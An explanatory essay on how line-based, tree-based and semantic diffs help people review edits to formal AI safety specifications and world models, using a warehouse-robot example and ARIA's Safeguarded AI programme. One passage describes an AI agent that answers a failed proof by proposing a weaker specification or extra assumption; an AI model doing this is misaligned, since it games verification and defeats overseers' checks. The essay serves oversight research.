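# How diff tools help people review changes to AI safety specifications

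## What the reviewer of a specification change has to decide

A diff is a computer-generated list of the differences between two versions of a document. When a programmer proposes a change to a program, a tool marks the added and removed lines, and a colleague reads them before accepting or rejecting the change. Some AI safety researchers want people to review formal specifications in much the same way. A formal specification states, in a language with exact meaning, which behaviours of a system are acceptable. Under these proposals, a computer checks a proof that an AI system meets its specification, while people are responsible for the specification, including every later edit to it. If they miss a bad edit, the computer may accept a valid proof of the wrong statement.

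The reviewers' decision therefore depends a good deal on what the diff shows them. If it marks every altered character, they can miss the one edit that matters among dozens that don't. They can also miss it if the diff leaves too much out.

### World model, specification and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of designs that share three parts. The world model is a formal description of the system's surroundings. The safety specification formally defines which effects on those surroundings are acceptable. The verifier produces evidence, ideally a formal proof, that the AI system satisfies the specification in the world the model describes.

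A verifier needs a world model because most safety requirements concern outcomes. Without one, it can only relate a system's inputs to its outputs. It might prove that a robot sends a brake command whenever its sensor reports an obstacle. To prove that the robot never hits anyone, it also needs information about how quickly the robot stops, how far the sensor reaches and what the people nearby may do. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and readable, so they suggest that the world model give a set of things a person might do, and that the verifier check the specification against each one. A larger set makes the proof more valuable but harder to find.

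Any such proof applies to reality only as far as the world model is accurate. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system that provably meets its specification in the model will meet it in reality over n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For an error rate of one in a thousand and a run of a thousand steps, that lower bound is about 37%.

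### The gatekeeper, and where the trust ends up

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder, has backed this approach with £59 million through its Safeguarded AI programme. The programme's original thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), proposed a "gatekeeper", an AI-built safeguard that lets another AI system act only within agreed limits. In outline, AI models talk with experts and stakeholders, read scientific papers and data, and draft patches (small proposed edits) to the world model and the specification. The results go into a version control system, which is software that records every version of a document and who changed what. People audit and review every patch. Another AI model then searches for a proof that the system to be deployed meets the current specification, and a proof checker accepts or rejects what it finds.

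The statement that the checker has to confirm looks, slightly simplified, like this:

for every starting condition C in the set I: probability(the system's trajectory from C is unsafe) ≤ p

An editor can make the statement easier to prove in three ways. Dropping conditions from I reduces the situations the proof has to cover, narrowing the definition of "unsafe" means fewer outcomes count as unsafe, and raising p allows a higher probability of unsafe outcomes. Each edit may look small, and the definition of "unsafe" may not be near the statement that uses it. For example, one sample specification in the thesis limits the probability that the AI system harms someone who would have been unharmed had it done nothing to one in ten thousand. "Harmed" is defined separately, so its definition can change while that sentence stays the same.

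The proof itself needs much less human attention. Proofs are hard to find but easy to check, and Dalrymple and colleagues estimate that a checker takes only a few hundred lines of human-written code. Someone has to understand that code, but nobody has to understand the proof or the AI system it concerns. An untrusted AI model can search for the proof because a faulty proof will fail the check. The checker will check a changed statement as strictly as the old one, but it cannot detect whether the change made the statement worse.

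Nora Ammann, who now directs the programme, wrote in its revised thesis of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, that as proof search grows, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". The trust base is everything that has to be right for the guarantee to mean anything. Automation shrinks it, so the guarantee depends more heavily on what remains.

A further worry is that an AI agent that writes both the specifications and the proofs could respond to a failed proof by proposing a weaker specification, meaning one that allows everything the old one allows and more, or an extra assumption for the world model. Either edit might be reasonable on its merits, and either might allow a proof to succeed. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple argued that a proof checker gives AI models feedback that is much harder to game than a set of tests,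 because a proof has to cover all cases and not only the tested ones. This is true as long as the specification doesn't change. When an agent proposes changing it, human review of the edit is the main safeguard left.

### What ARIA has asked for

ARIA planned for version control from the first call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2024). It wanted stakeholders to be able to keep adjusting a specification as needs changed and surprises arose. It asked for languages in which a small change to one component carries through to the whole system and requires only small changes to the proofs.

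In a forum post titled *version controlling worldmodels in safeguarded AI*, Dougherty (2024) asked why git and lockfiles would not be enough. Git, the version control program that most programmers use, normally shows a change as a line-based diff, which lists the lines of text added and removed. A lockfile pins the exact version of everything a program depends on, directly or indirectly. Together they would reliably record that something a specification depends on had changed, but they would not show a reviewer whether the change affected what the specification allows.

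In *Safeguarded AI* (2025), a £14.2 million funding call, ARIA sought a distributed version control system for "structured artifacts" (world models and safety specifications), along with software to check proofs and return counterexamples or useful error messages when a check fails. It also sought interfaces for experts to audit, review and edit models, and to update specifications when a counterexample exposed a fault.

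In her May 2026 thesis, Ammann says the system should store programs, specifications and proofs as structured objects instead of text files, and merge parallel edits by working on those objects. When two edits clash, it should identify the constraint they jointly violate, where an ordinary tool would show only the clashing text. For auditing, she wants tools that show reviewers edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. For overseeing work that moves far faster than people are used to, she wants tools that direct attention to where people need it most and let them trace why a change was made. Dalrymple and colleagues had already suggested that AI systems could do some of this by generating cases on which two candidate specifications differ. Such a case is a witness, a concrete situation that one version allows and the other forbids.

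These statements describe what a funder wants and contain no evidence that any particular display works. In its 2025 call, ARIA proposed to judge the interfaces by user reviews from the other teams in the programme, covering relevance, usefulness and performance. Such reviews will show whether people want to use a tool, but testing whether it helps them catch more bad edits would mean planting some and counting how many they catch. According to *Safeguarded AI* (Vilkinsons, 2026), the software company HASH now leads the interaction work and is looking at how people and AI agents write and audit world models, specifications and proof certificates together.

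The programme has since turned towards making society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity, after Ammann judged that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper workflow had become less likely. The current programme page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, lists eight new projects, worth £22 million in total, that test whether AI can help prove production software and hardware secure. In its notice for that funding, *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA asked for machine-checked proofs "under clearly stated threat models and assumptions". The reviewer still faces the same problem, because the threat model, which states what an attacker can and cannot do, takes the place of the world model. Someone who quietly removes one of the attacker's abilities from it makes the software easier to prove secure without making it any safer.

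### Consequential and cosmetic edits

An edit is consequential if it changes which behaviours are allowed or which systems pass verification, and cosmetic if it changes only the text. An edit to the specification can change the allowed behaviours directly. An edit to the world model leaves the specification's wording alone but can still change which systems pass, because the verifier now tests them against different surroundings. In this definition, a system passes if it meets the specification in the world model, so an edit that only makes a formula harder for a search program to prove is cosmetic.

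The definition covers only formal meaning, which people don't read directly but infer from names, layout and comments. If an editor only renames a condition from "near" to "touching", every proof still holds and the edit is cosmetic by definition. Yet the next reader may well believe that a rule about people nearby applies only on contact, and may approve a later edit because of that belief. A tool that hides all cosmetic edits would hide this one. Names matter even more because many people find formal logic hard to read.

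A consequential edit can be correct. People change specifications because they want different behaviour, so most consequential edits are presumably deliberate. The reviewer has to decide whether an edit changes what the specification allows or which systems pass and, if it does, whether people want that change. A computer can often settle the first question, since it is a matter of logic, but the second depends on purposes that may appear nowhere in the text.

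*Specification Engineering*, a report by Chechik, Kang and colleagues on a research seminar held in September 2025 at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany, concluded that researchers understand little about what makes a specification "correct" or how to confirm that it reflects what its users intend. Specialists can therefore give a reviewer little help with this judgement. Federico Mora, a participant who works on AI-written programs, pointed out that a specification can be too restrictive and block good programs, or too forgiving and let bad ones through. Getting a specification right can also take a lot of work. Another participant, Pamela Zave, reported that 62% of the code in her formal model of computer networks exists only to check that the model describes what she means it to describe.

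### A warehouse robot and five edits

A small example makes the distinction concrete. A robot carries goods around a warehouse where people also work. Its specification consists of two definitions:

```
near = distance to a person < 2 m
safe = always ( (if near, then speed ≤ 0.5 m/s) and (load ≤ 100 kg) )
```

The robot must be "safe" at every moment. It must never carry more than 100 kg, and it must slow down when a person is near. A separate world model describes how the robot and people move, and allows people to come within 2 m of the robot.

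Now take five edits, each made separately to the original:

1. An editor re-wraps the definition of "safe" so that it runs over two lines.
2. An editor renames "near" to "close" throughout.
3. An editor swaps the two conditions inside "safe", so that the load limit comes before the speed limit.
4. An editor changes 2 m to 1 m in the definition of "near".
5. An editor adds to the world model the assumption that the distance to a person is always at least 2 m.

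Edits 1 to 3 are cosmetic, but edits 4 and 5 are consequential. A reviewer can't tell them apart by how much text changed, because edit 2 touches both definitions, while edit 4 replaces a single digit and edit 5 leaves the specification unchanged.

Edit 4 also shows why the reviewer still has work to do after a tool flags a change. The people who run the warehouse may have wanted this one, perhaps because robots that slow down for everyone within 2 m keep blocking the aisles and 1 m still leaves plenty of room to stop. Or somebody may have mistyped. The reviewer can't tell which from the two definitions and has to ask the people who run the warehouse.

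### Kinds of evidence

Several kinds of evidence can help show which diffs are useful for this job. Mathematical analysis of an algorithm establishes what a diff can detect in principle. Benchmark tests measure how accurate or compact a tool's output is on real material, without involving readers. Controlled experiments can show that a display causes people to find more or fewer errors, often by planting errors, called seeded defects, and checking whether reviewers find them. The tasks tend to be short and the texts small. User studies of new displays are better at finding out whether people can use a design and like it than at counting what they miss. Records of code review cover many real changes, but nobody has a full list of the errors in those changes, so the records provide little evidence of what reviewers missed. Everyday use of a tool shows that its method can handle real workloads.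 Much of this evidence comes from people reviewing ordinary program code and applies to AI safety specifications only by analogy.

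## How line-based and tree-based diffs are computed

A diff program usually has only the old and new versions of a file to work from, so it has to work out a set of edits that would turn one into the other. There are always many such sets, including deleting the whole old file and inserting the whole new one, which would not help a reviewer. The set a reviewer sees depends on the units the program compares and on what it counts as a single edit.

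### Comparing lines

A line-based diff treats each version as a sequence of lines and checks only whether two lines are equal. It looks for the longest common subsequence, which is the longest list of lines that appear in both versions in the same order, even if other lines come between them. It treats these lines as unchanged, and reports the remaining lines of the old version as deleted and those of the new version as inserted. The resulting list of changes is called an edit script.

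If the old version has N lines, the new version has M lines, and their common subsequence has L lines, the script contains D = N + M − 2L edits. Keeping as many lines as possible therefore gives the shortest script.

Take an old file ABCABBA and a new file CBABAC, where each letter stands for a line. One of their longest common subsequences is CABA, with four letters, so the shortest script has 7 + 6 − 8 = 5 edits:

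- delete the first A and the first B, then keep C
- insert B, then keep A and B
- delete the next B, keep the final A, and insert C

BABA and CBBA are also common subsequences of length four, and each leads to a different script of five edits. Even in this small example, length alone doesn't determine which edits the program should show.

Myers (1986), in *An O(ND) Difference Algorithm and Its Variations*, turned the search for the shortest edit script into a route-finding problem on a grid, with the old file along the top and the new file down the side. A step to the right deletes a line of the old file, and a step down inserts a line of the new one. Where the two lines match, a diagonal step keeps the line. Every route from the top left corner to the bottom right is an edit script, and the shortest script is the route with the fewest steps right and down.

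Myers's algorithm finds the furthest points it can reach with no edits, then with one edit, then with two, taking every available diagonal step because these don't count as edits. It stores only the furthest point on each diagonal of the grid, since being further along the same diagonal is never worse. The table shows the search for ABCABBA and CBABAC. At the point (3, 1), the script accounts for the first three letters of the old file and the first letter of the new file.

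| Edits used | Furthest points reached |
|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) |
| 1 | (0, 1), (1, 0) |
| 2 | (2, 4), (2, 2), (3, 1) |
| 3 | (3, 6), (4, 5), (5, 4), (5, 2) |
| 4 | (4, 6), (5, 5), (7, 5), (7, 3) |
| 5 | (7, 6), the end |

The successful route goes through (1, 0), (3, 1), (5, 4) and (7, 5), which gives the script listed above.

The worst-case running time is proportional to (N + M) × D. Myers expected D to be small in practice, because people usually compare a file with a slightly altered copy. For two 10,000-line versions that differ by 20 edits, (N + M) × D is 400,000, whereas comparing every old line with every new one would take 100 million comparisons. On randomly generated files, the expected time is lower, proportional to N + M + D².

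Myers's scripts contain only insertions and deletions. He acknowledged that commands such as "move" are closer to how people edit, but including them would have changed the optimisation problem. So if someone moves a ten-line definition, a line-based diff shows ten deleted lines in one place and ten inserted lines in another. To find out whether a number changed during the move, a reviewer has to compare the two blocks by eye.

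### Patience, histogram and whitespace options

Git's manual page *diff-algorithm-option* lists Myers's algorithm as the default, along with three alternatives. To save time, the default doesn't always find the shortest possible edit script. The "minimal" option takes the extra time to do so. The "patience" and "histogram" options change which lines Git matches first.

Bram Cohen invented patience diff. *The patience diff algorithm* (2017) explains that it is a method of matching lines, and that another algorithm can do the rest. The program first matches lines that occur exactly once in each version, then works on the stretches between them. These unique lines are much safer anchors because a match between two blank lines or closing brackets, which may occur hundreds of times, is weak evidence that they are the same line.

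*One case where patience diff does much better*, a mailing-list post, describes a programmer adding a second function below an existing one, with the same last two lines. Python's standard comparison library tends to show those two lines as new in the first function, and to treat the first function's original lines as the end of the second. Patience diff gives the more natural result, which shows the whole second function as new. Both diffs add five lines, so they can't be ranked by length. Specifications often contain runs of similar definitions, so their diffs would be prone to the same mix-up.

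Patience diff needs unique lines, however. In JGit, a version of Git written in Java, the patience implementation replaced one whole sequence with the other when there were no unique lines, according to a note in its source code. The note survives in *Delete PatienceDiff*, the change that removed the implementation. The histogram option extends the idea to lines that are rare but not unique. A proposed change to Git's manual, *Documentation/diff-options* (2018), described histogram as often the fastest option but gave a pair of files on which it does badly. One file lists the numbers from 1 to 100, and the other lists 99 followed by the odd numbers from 1 to 97. The shortest edit script would keep those 49 odd numbers in place.

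Whitespace options change which lines a diff program treats as equal. *Suppressing Differences in Blank and Tab Spacing*, a section of the manual for the GNU diff program, describes an option that ignores spaces at the end of a line and treats any run of spaces within it as equivalent to any other. This option hides a change from one space to two. It doesn't hide re-wrapping, because the program still compares individual lines, and a definition split across two lines doesn't match the same definition on one line.

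Line-based tools work on text in any language and never fail to parse it, which is probably a large part of why they have lasted. Research has moved mainly to trees, but *BDiff* (2025) notes that working programmers still use text-based tools widely. According to Alikhanifard and Tsantalis (2024), most code review tools, including GitHub's, run Myers's algorithm on lines. The drawback is that a line isn't a unit of meaning in most formal languages. *Understanding Code Change with Micro-Changes* (Chen, Lanza and Hayashi, 2024) shows a diff of nearly 40 lines from a Java project in which the programmer had only inverted one condition and moved a block of code to match.

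### Comparing trees

A tree-based diff first runs each version through a parser, which turns the text into a syntax tree. With a suitable parser, the warehouse robot's specification might become:

```
specification
├─ definition
│  ├─ near
│  └─ <
│     ├─ distance to a person
│     └─ 2 m
└─ definition
   ├─ safe
   └─ always
      └─ and
         ├─ if-then
         │  ├─ near
         │  └─ ≤
         │     ├─ speed
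         │     └─ 0.5 m/s
         └─ ≤
            ├─ load
            └─ 100 kg
```

In the tree, each entry is a node, the nodes beneath it are its descendants, and line breaks are not recorded. *Fine-grained and Accurate Source Code Differencing* (Falleri, Morandat and colleagues, 2014) introduced GumTree, the tool on which most later research builds. GumTree first matches old nodes to new ones, which is the hard part, and then derives the edit script from those pairs.

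Suppose an editor changes 2 m to 1 m, as in edit 4 of the warehouse example. GumTree first looks for identical subtrees, starting with the tallest. The two complete trees differ, so it compares the subtrees below them. The definition of "safe" is the same in both versions, so GumTree matches all twelve of its nodes at once. It skips the smallest subtrees at this stage because a single name or number can appear in many places.

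GumTree then works from the bottom up to find containers, which are nodes that aren't identical but hold much of the same material. For two candidate nodes of the same type, it calculates a similarity score:

similarity = 2 × (descendants matched with each other) ÷ (descendants of the old node + descendants of the new node)

The top node, "specification", has 17 descendants in each version. Twelve of them match, so the score is 24 ÷ 34, or about 0.71. This exceeds both thresholds that Falleri and colleagues used in their tests, 0.2 and 0.5. Once GumTree has matched two containers, it searches more thoroughly among the unmatched nodes inside them, as long as there are fewer than about 100. Here it matches the two definitions of "near", including their values, 2 m and 1 m, since both are numbers.

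GumTree then derives the script by fixed rules. It reports a new node without a partner as an insert and an old node without one as a delete. If partners have different text, it reports an update. If they are in different places, it reports a move, and everything beneath the node moves with it. The script for edit 4 is a single update, from 2 m to 1 m.

The thorough search inside containers is slow, and its running time grows with the cube of the number of nodes. Ten years later, *Fine-grained, accurate and scalable source code differencing*, by Falleri and Martinez, presented a faster substitute that pairs identical pieces first, then pieces with the same shape but different words, and finally nodes that are the only ones of their type. The original method was already fast enough for daily use, averaging 20 milliseconds per changed file on one Java project and 74 on one JavaScript project,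 although a plain text diff was typically 18 to 30 times faster.

A tree-based diff tool needs a parser for each language it handles. *SoliDiffy*, for example, is a 2024 adaptation of GumTree to Solidity, a language for programs that run on blockchains. Anyone who wants tree-based diffs of safety specifications has to do similar work for the specification language and update the parser as the language changes.

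A syntax tree can also leave out text that reviewers read. In *srcDiff* (2026), Decker, Al-Ramadan and colleagues complain that tree-based tools commonly discard comments and whitespace, even though developers routinely read and edit comments. In a specification, the reason for a limit may appear only in a comment. Their tool, srcDiff, keeps the complete text and attaches the tree to it.

### How difftastic differs

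Difftastic, a tree-based command-line tool for programmers, compares files without GumTree's separate matching stage. It converts each version into nested lists and looks for the shortest route through pairs of positions, one in each version. At every step it can treat the next old item as removed, treat the next new item as added, or keep an item that is the same in both. Keeping an item adds less to the route's length than removing or adding one. This is close to Myers's grid, with extra rules for entering and leaving a nested list. The graph of possible routes can become enormous, and difftastic runs slowly and uses a lot of memory on files with many changes.

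Difftastic can only mark content as kept, removed or added, so it shows moved content as a removal and an addition. It also treats order as significant everywhere. In an example from its documentation, difftastic reports a change when a set written as (1, 2) is rewritten as (2, 1), even though order makes no difference to a set.

If difftastic can't parse a file, it falls back by default to a line-based diff. The documentation calls this a conservative choice, meant to keep the tool from ever treating two syntactically different files as the same. This suits safety reviewers, because a false "no change" could let a bad edit through unread, which is worse than losing some time to an over-long diff.

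### Why matching is a guess

Falleri and colleagues illustrate GumTree with a small Java function that returns "Foo!" when its input is 0. In the new version, it returns "Bar" for 0 and "Foo!" for −1. One step in GumTree's script moves the statement returning "Foo!" into the new branch. The programmer may have done the same, or may have typed "Bar" over "Foo!" and written the new branch from scratch. Both ways of editing produce the same file, so no algorithm could tell from the two versions which one the programmer used.

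Applying any of these edit scripts to the old version produces the new one, so a bad match can't misstate the final text. But it can mislead a reviewer about how the text changed. If a diff pairs a deleted safety condition with an unrelated new one, the reviewer may think the old condition was reworded rather than removed.

Falleri and colleagues wrote that a developer wants an edit script that reflects what happened, never the theoretically shortest one. They also had a practical reason not to insist on the shortest script. Finding it is NP-hard once scripts can include moves, so no known method can do it quickly on every large case. Yet they also judged GumTree by the length of its scripts, which they called a "proxy to the cognitive load" of understanding a change.

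Alikhanifard and Tsantalis dispute that. In one of their examples, from the build tool Buck, a programmer moved most of a function called getAllPaths into a new function, getAllPathsWork, and had the old function call the new one. GumTree matched the original getAllPaths with getAllPathsWork because they had more code in common, which gave a shorter script. The result looks as though someone had renamed getAllPaths. An accurate diff needs a longer script that shows most of the statements as moved.

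Decker and colleagues based srcDiff's rules on how programmers tend to edit, and they too reject the shortest diff as the goal. For example, srcDiff always pairs two functions with the same name, however much their contents have changed, and it recognises when someone has wrapped existing code in a new condition.

Falleri and Martinez found that participants preferred 90% of the shorter scripts they compared, so brevity seems a reasonable guide most of the time. It is a poor guide when someone reorganises a file, which is when a reviewer most needs help from the diff. The thresholds also affect the result, so one tool can describe the same edit differently depending on its configuration. *Hyperparameter Optimization for AST Differencing* (2020) describes a way to search for settings that give shorter scripts.

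### Four limits in the design

Alikhanifard and Tsantalis attribute most of the misleading diffs they found to tool designers trying to support every programming language with the same algorithm. These tools can't use what a programmer knows about a particular language. The examples below all come from Java projects, but each problem could also occur in diffs of specifications.

GumTree can match each node to only one node in the other version. When a programmer replaces two copies of some code with a single shared function, both copies correspond to the same new code. In a change to the storage system Alluxio, GumTree matched one copy correctly and matched the other to unrelated new code. Someone editing a specification could cause the same problem by replacing two identical speed limits with one named definition. The reviewer would want to see that both limits remain, but the diff might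 show one of them changing into something else.

A parser may give the same label to the names of types, variables and functions, so GumTree can match a name of one kind with a name of another. In the code-checking tool Checkstyle, a programmer replaced a loop with an equivalent chain of function calls, and GumTree paired a variable called "resource" with a call to a function called "stream". In the robot's specification, "near" names a condition and "speed" names a measured quantity. If the parser labels both as names, a tool could wrongly match them.

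Most tree-based tools compare one old file with one new file. In a change to the database CrateDB, two functions moved out of a file and two others moved into it. GumTree compared only the old and new versions of that file, so it matched the two removed functions with the two added ones, as though someone had renamed them. A large world model would probably span many files, and people would sometimes move definitions between them.

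GumTree can miss refactoring, which means reorganising code without changing what it does, for example by renaming something or giving a repeated expression its own name. In a change to Spring Boot, a framework for web applications, a programmer renamed the variable "object" to "item" and introduced a new variable, "itemKey". GumTree's diff instead shows "object" changing to "item" in one place and to "itemKey" in another.

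Programmers also tend to mix refactoring with other edits. Alikhanifard and Tsantalis cite research by Negara and colleagues in which programmers had edited or further refactored 46% of refactored items in the same commit (a saved set of changes). Suppose an editor renames "near" to "close" and changes 2 m to 1 m at the same time. GumTree would report three updates, two for the name and one for the distance, without distinguishing the distance change from the others. A real specification might use the name two hundred times. A tool that recognised the rename could report it once and list the distance change separately.

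Alikhanifard and Tsantalis built such a tool for Java by extending RefactoringMiner, a program that detects refactorings. The tool first pairs functions that have the same name and inputs. If a call to a new function has replaced part of an old one, the tool looks for the missing code in the new function. It can pair one piece of old code with several pieces of new code, and it compares all the files in a commit together. However, someone has to write rules like these for each language, and recognising the pattern of a refactoring doesn't prove that the behaviour stayed the same.

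### The five edits in both kinds of diff

The table shows both methods applied to the five edits from the warehouse example, using GumTree's four kinds of action for the tree-based diff. It assumes the world model lists each assumption on a separate line.

| Edit | Type | Line-based diff | Tree-based diff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Re-wrap "safe" over two lines | Cosmetic | 1 line deleted, 2 inserted | No change |
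| 2. Rename "near" to "close" | Cosmetic | 2 lines deleted, 2 inserted | 2 updates |
| 3. Swap the two conditions in "safe" | Cosmetic | 1 line deleted, 1 inserted | 1 move |
| 4. Change 2 m to 1 m | Consequential | 1 line deleted, 1 inserted | 1 update |
| 5. Assume people stay at least 2 m away | Consequential | 1 line inserted in the world model | 1 assumption inserted in the world model |

The tree-based diff improves on the line-based diff by omitting edit 1 and marking the others more precisely. In edit 4, it points to the number, whereas a line-based diff marks the whole line and gives edits 3 and 4 the same count. But the tree-based diff still reports the rename and the swap, which are both cosmetic. Both methods show reviewers where the text or its structure changed, but not whether the meaning changed.

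Someone could try to remove the swap by sorting the parts of every "and" alphabetically before running the diff. Difftastic's documentation suggests something similar for JSON, a data format in which the order of named fields usually doesn't matter. For a specification, whoever writes the sorting step has to know which operators allow it. Swapping the two sides of "and" doesn't change the meaning, but swapping the two sides of "if near, then slow" gives a rule that the robot may go slowly only when someone is near. Sorting is therefore a first step towards comparing meanings, but it doesn't help when an editor rewrites a condition in a different but equivalent form.

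An edit is cosmetic if it leaves the syntax trees of all the specification and world model files unchanged. Difftastic can check whether two files have the same tree without calculating a diff, and a project could use that check to spare reviewers pure reformatting. The check has to cover everything the specification relies on. In edit 4, the tree for "safe" doesn't change, but "safe" now allows the robot to pass a person at full speed from 1.5 m away. Neither method marks the definition of "safe" as affected. The reviewer will spot the connection between the edit and "safe" here, but could easily miss it in a large specification.

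In edit 5, the only sign of trouble is a new line in the world model that looks like an ordinary fact about the warehouse. To see its effect, the reviewer has to remember that "near" means closer than 2 m, and work out that "near" can never be true after the edit, so the speed limit never applies.

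## How semantic diffs compare what two versions allow

A semantic diff compares the meanings of two versions instead of their wording. It reports behaviours that one version allows and the other forbids, and can show the reviewer an example. If there are no such behaviours, the edit didn't change what the specification allows, however much text was rewritten.

### The operator and its four outcomes

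Maoz, Ringert and Rumpe (2014), in *A Manifesto for Semantic Model Differencing*, define the comparison for any language in which a text picks out a set of allowed cases:

diff(new, old) = all the cases that the new version allows and the old version forbids

Each of these cases is called a witness, and its form depends on the language. For a diagram of a company's records, a witness is a particular collection of employees, managers and tasks. For a workflow, it is a sequence of steps. For the warehouse robot, it is a combination of distance, speed and load.

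The order of the two versions matters. The set diff(new, old) contains everything the edit newly allows, and diff(old, new) contains everything it newly forbids. A tool that checks whether each set is empty can give one of four answers:

| Does the edit newly allow anything? | Does it newly forbid anything? | The new version is |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | equivalent |
| Yes | No | weaker |
| No | Yes | stronger |
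| Yes | Yes | incomparable |

Maoz and colleagues try this on a company's workflow for hiring people. When the company introduced key cards, an editor added a step for issuing them. The new workflow was incomparable with the old one, since it ruled out some sequences of steps and allowed others that were not possible before. It also had a bug that let the company assign someone to a project before giving them a card to enter the building. The next version was stronger, meaning that it ruled out some sequences and allowed no new ones. The faulty sequence was among those ruled out, so the diff confirmed the fix.

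In a later edit, someone moved the point where the paths for internal and external employees join, so that external employees would report to managers too. The semantic diff's only witness was a sequence for an external employee, so nothing had changed for internal ones. A reader looking at the diagram could easily think both groups were affected, because the edited part covers both.

### How a solver finds a witness or rules one out

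If a specification consists of conditions on numbers and yes-or-no facts, a tool can find out what an edit newly allows by building a single formula from the two versions:

new and not old

The diff tool passes this formula to a solver, a program that looks for values that make a formula true. Any values it finds are called a witness. A solver can also prove that no such values exist by deriving consequences from the conditions until two of them contradict each other, which may rule out infinitely many values at once. The tool then runs the solver again on "old and not new" to complete the comparison.

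Some specifications restrict sequences of events, such as a rule that a robot must stay still after an emergency stop until someone resets it. A tool can turn each version into a state machine, which lists the states a system can be in and the actions that lead from one to another. The University of Ottawa's *The meaning of behavior specifications (semantics)* describes a simple check for whether one machine allows anything that another doesn't. The tool adds a state called Fail to the second machine, and sends every action that the machine doesn't allow to that state. It then runs the two machines side by side. If they can reach a point where the second machine is in Fail, the actions leading there are a witness. If the tool has explored every reachable pair of states without reaching Fail, there is no witness. (The second machine must have at most one next state for each action, or the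 check can raise false alarms.)

*NeuroSTAR* (2026) extends this approach to several candidate formulas for the same requirement. For each candidate, the tool builds one machine that accepts only the sequences unique to that candidate, and another that accepts the sequences that candidate rejects but at least one other allows. It then generates example sequences from both machines.

### The warehouse robot again

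The robot's specification applies the same test at every moment, so comparing the versions at a single moment is enough. Edits 1 to 3 re-wrapped a line, renamed "near" to "close" and swapped two conditions. For these edits, the solver finds no witness in either direction. Line breaks don't reach the solver, the tool replaces both "near" and "close" with their shared definition of a distance below 2 m, and the order of two conditions joined by "and" makes no difference.

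The rename would be harder to handle if "near" had no definition, as is the case for basic quantities such as speed. If "speed" were renamed "velocity", a solver would treat the two as unrelated. Maoz and colleagues suggest running a syntactic matching first to pair up renamed items, so the semantic diff would depend on a tree-based tool's uncertain matches.

Edit 4 changes 2 m to 1 m. To see what it newly allows, the solver needs values that satisfy both of these lines:

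- new: (if distance < 1 m, then speed ≤ 0.5 m/s) and load ≤ 100 kg
- not old: (distance < 2 m and speed > 0.5 m/s) or load > 100 kg

The new version caps the load at 100 kg, so the old version must forbid the case because of speed, which means the distance is below 2 m and the speed is above 0.5 m/s. The new version allows speeds above 0.5 m/s only at 1 m or more. The witnesses are therefore all cases with a distance of at least 1 m but below 2 m, a speed above 0.5 m/s and a load of at most 100 kg. A solver might return a distance of 1.5 m, a speed of 1.0 m/s and a load of 50 kg.

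A check in the other direction finds nothing that the old version allows and the new version forbids. The new version forbids a fast robot only within 1 m of a person, and the old version forbids that too, so the new version is weaker.

Edit 5 changes the world model to assume that people always stay at least 2 m away. It leaves the specification unchanged, so a semantic diff of the specification alone reports that the two versions are equivalent. But a controller that always drives at 3 m/s with a 50 kg load fails verification before the edit and passes after it.

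The speed rule has become vacuous, meaning it holds only because its condition can never arise. A tool can detect this by using the solver to look for a case in which the world model holds and someone is near. Such a case existed before the edit but not after it. Ben-David and Kupferman's *A Framework for Ranking Vacuity Results* explains that most methods detect vacuity by altering part of the specification and checking whether the result changes. Here, the same controller would still pass if someone lowered the speed limit to zero. The paper also notes that users find some vacuity warnings very informative and others meaningless. A rule that has always been vacuous may be a harmless leftover, but a reviewer will probably want to know if the edit made a rule vacuous.

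Vacuity checks miss milder edits. If the new assumption were that people stay at least 1.5 m away, someone could still be "near" at 1.8 m, so the speed rule would not be vacuous. But the verifier would no longer check cases where a robot speeds past a person at 1.2 m.

A more thorough method is to compare the model and the specification together, by running the diff on a combined statement:

if the world model allows this case, then the case is safe

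With edit 5, the solver can now return a distance of 1.5 m, a speed of 3 m/s and a load of 50 kg. This case was a violation under the old version, but it satisfies the new statement because the model now rules it out. The combination of model and specification is therefore weaker, although the specification itself hasn't changed. The reviewer can also use the witness to check the assumption, by finding out whether anyone in the warehouse ever comes within 1.5 m of a robot. If a fence keeps everyone out, the new assumption may be reasonable.

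In *Evolution-Aware Heuristics for GR(1) Realizability Checking*, Ma’ayan, Maoz and Ringert work with specifications from which a computer automatically builds a controller, if one exists. Each specification lists assumptions about the surroundings and guarantees the controller must meet. For each list, their tool reports separately whether an edit strengthened or weakened the conditions. They prove that if a controller existed before, one still exists after any edit that only strengthens assumptions, weakens guarantees or does both, and they use this result to skip slow computations. For a safety reviewer, these edits are suspicious because they could make a failed proof succeed.

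Ma’ayan and colleagues tested the tool on 3,100 pairs of successive versions that 11 teams of computer science students produced while writing specifications for robots. In 14% of the pairs, the text had changed but the tool found no change in meaning. In another 7%, a controller already existed and the edit only made its task easier. These were working drafts, saved whenever a student ran the tool, so the proportions could be quite different for finished changes submitted for review.

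### Margrave and access policies

Access policies state who may do what with which data. They have been a good testing ground for semantic diffs because most questions about them have yes-or-no answers. In *Verification and Change-Impact Analysis of Access-Control Policies* (2005), Fisler, Krishnamurthi and colleagues describe Margrave, a tool they built for policies written in XACML, a standard policy language. Their main example is a university's policy on grades. Faculty can assign and view both internal and external (final) grades, and students can receive external grades.

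The university then adds teaching assistants, and a careless editor gives them the same rights as faculty. When Margrave compares the two policies, it lists eight kinds of request that the old policy didn't cover and the new one permits, all involving a teaching assistant. The eight are the combinations of two kinds of grade (internal and external), two actions (assigning and viewing), and whether or not the assistant also has the student role. Four of them concern external grades, which teaching assistants should not be able to assign or view. Fisler and colleagues point out that an alert user could catch the mistake from this list without having written a formal rule about who may assign grades. With a corrected policy, the list contains only requests involving teaching assistants and internal grades.

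Margrave stores each policy as a decision diagram, a branching series of yes-or-no questions ("Is this person a student?", "Is the action to assign a grade?") that ends in a decision. The diagram merges repeated branches and leaves out questions that make no difference. To compare two policies, Margrave follows both diagrams at once and labels each endpoint with the pair of decisions, such as "deny, then permit".

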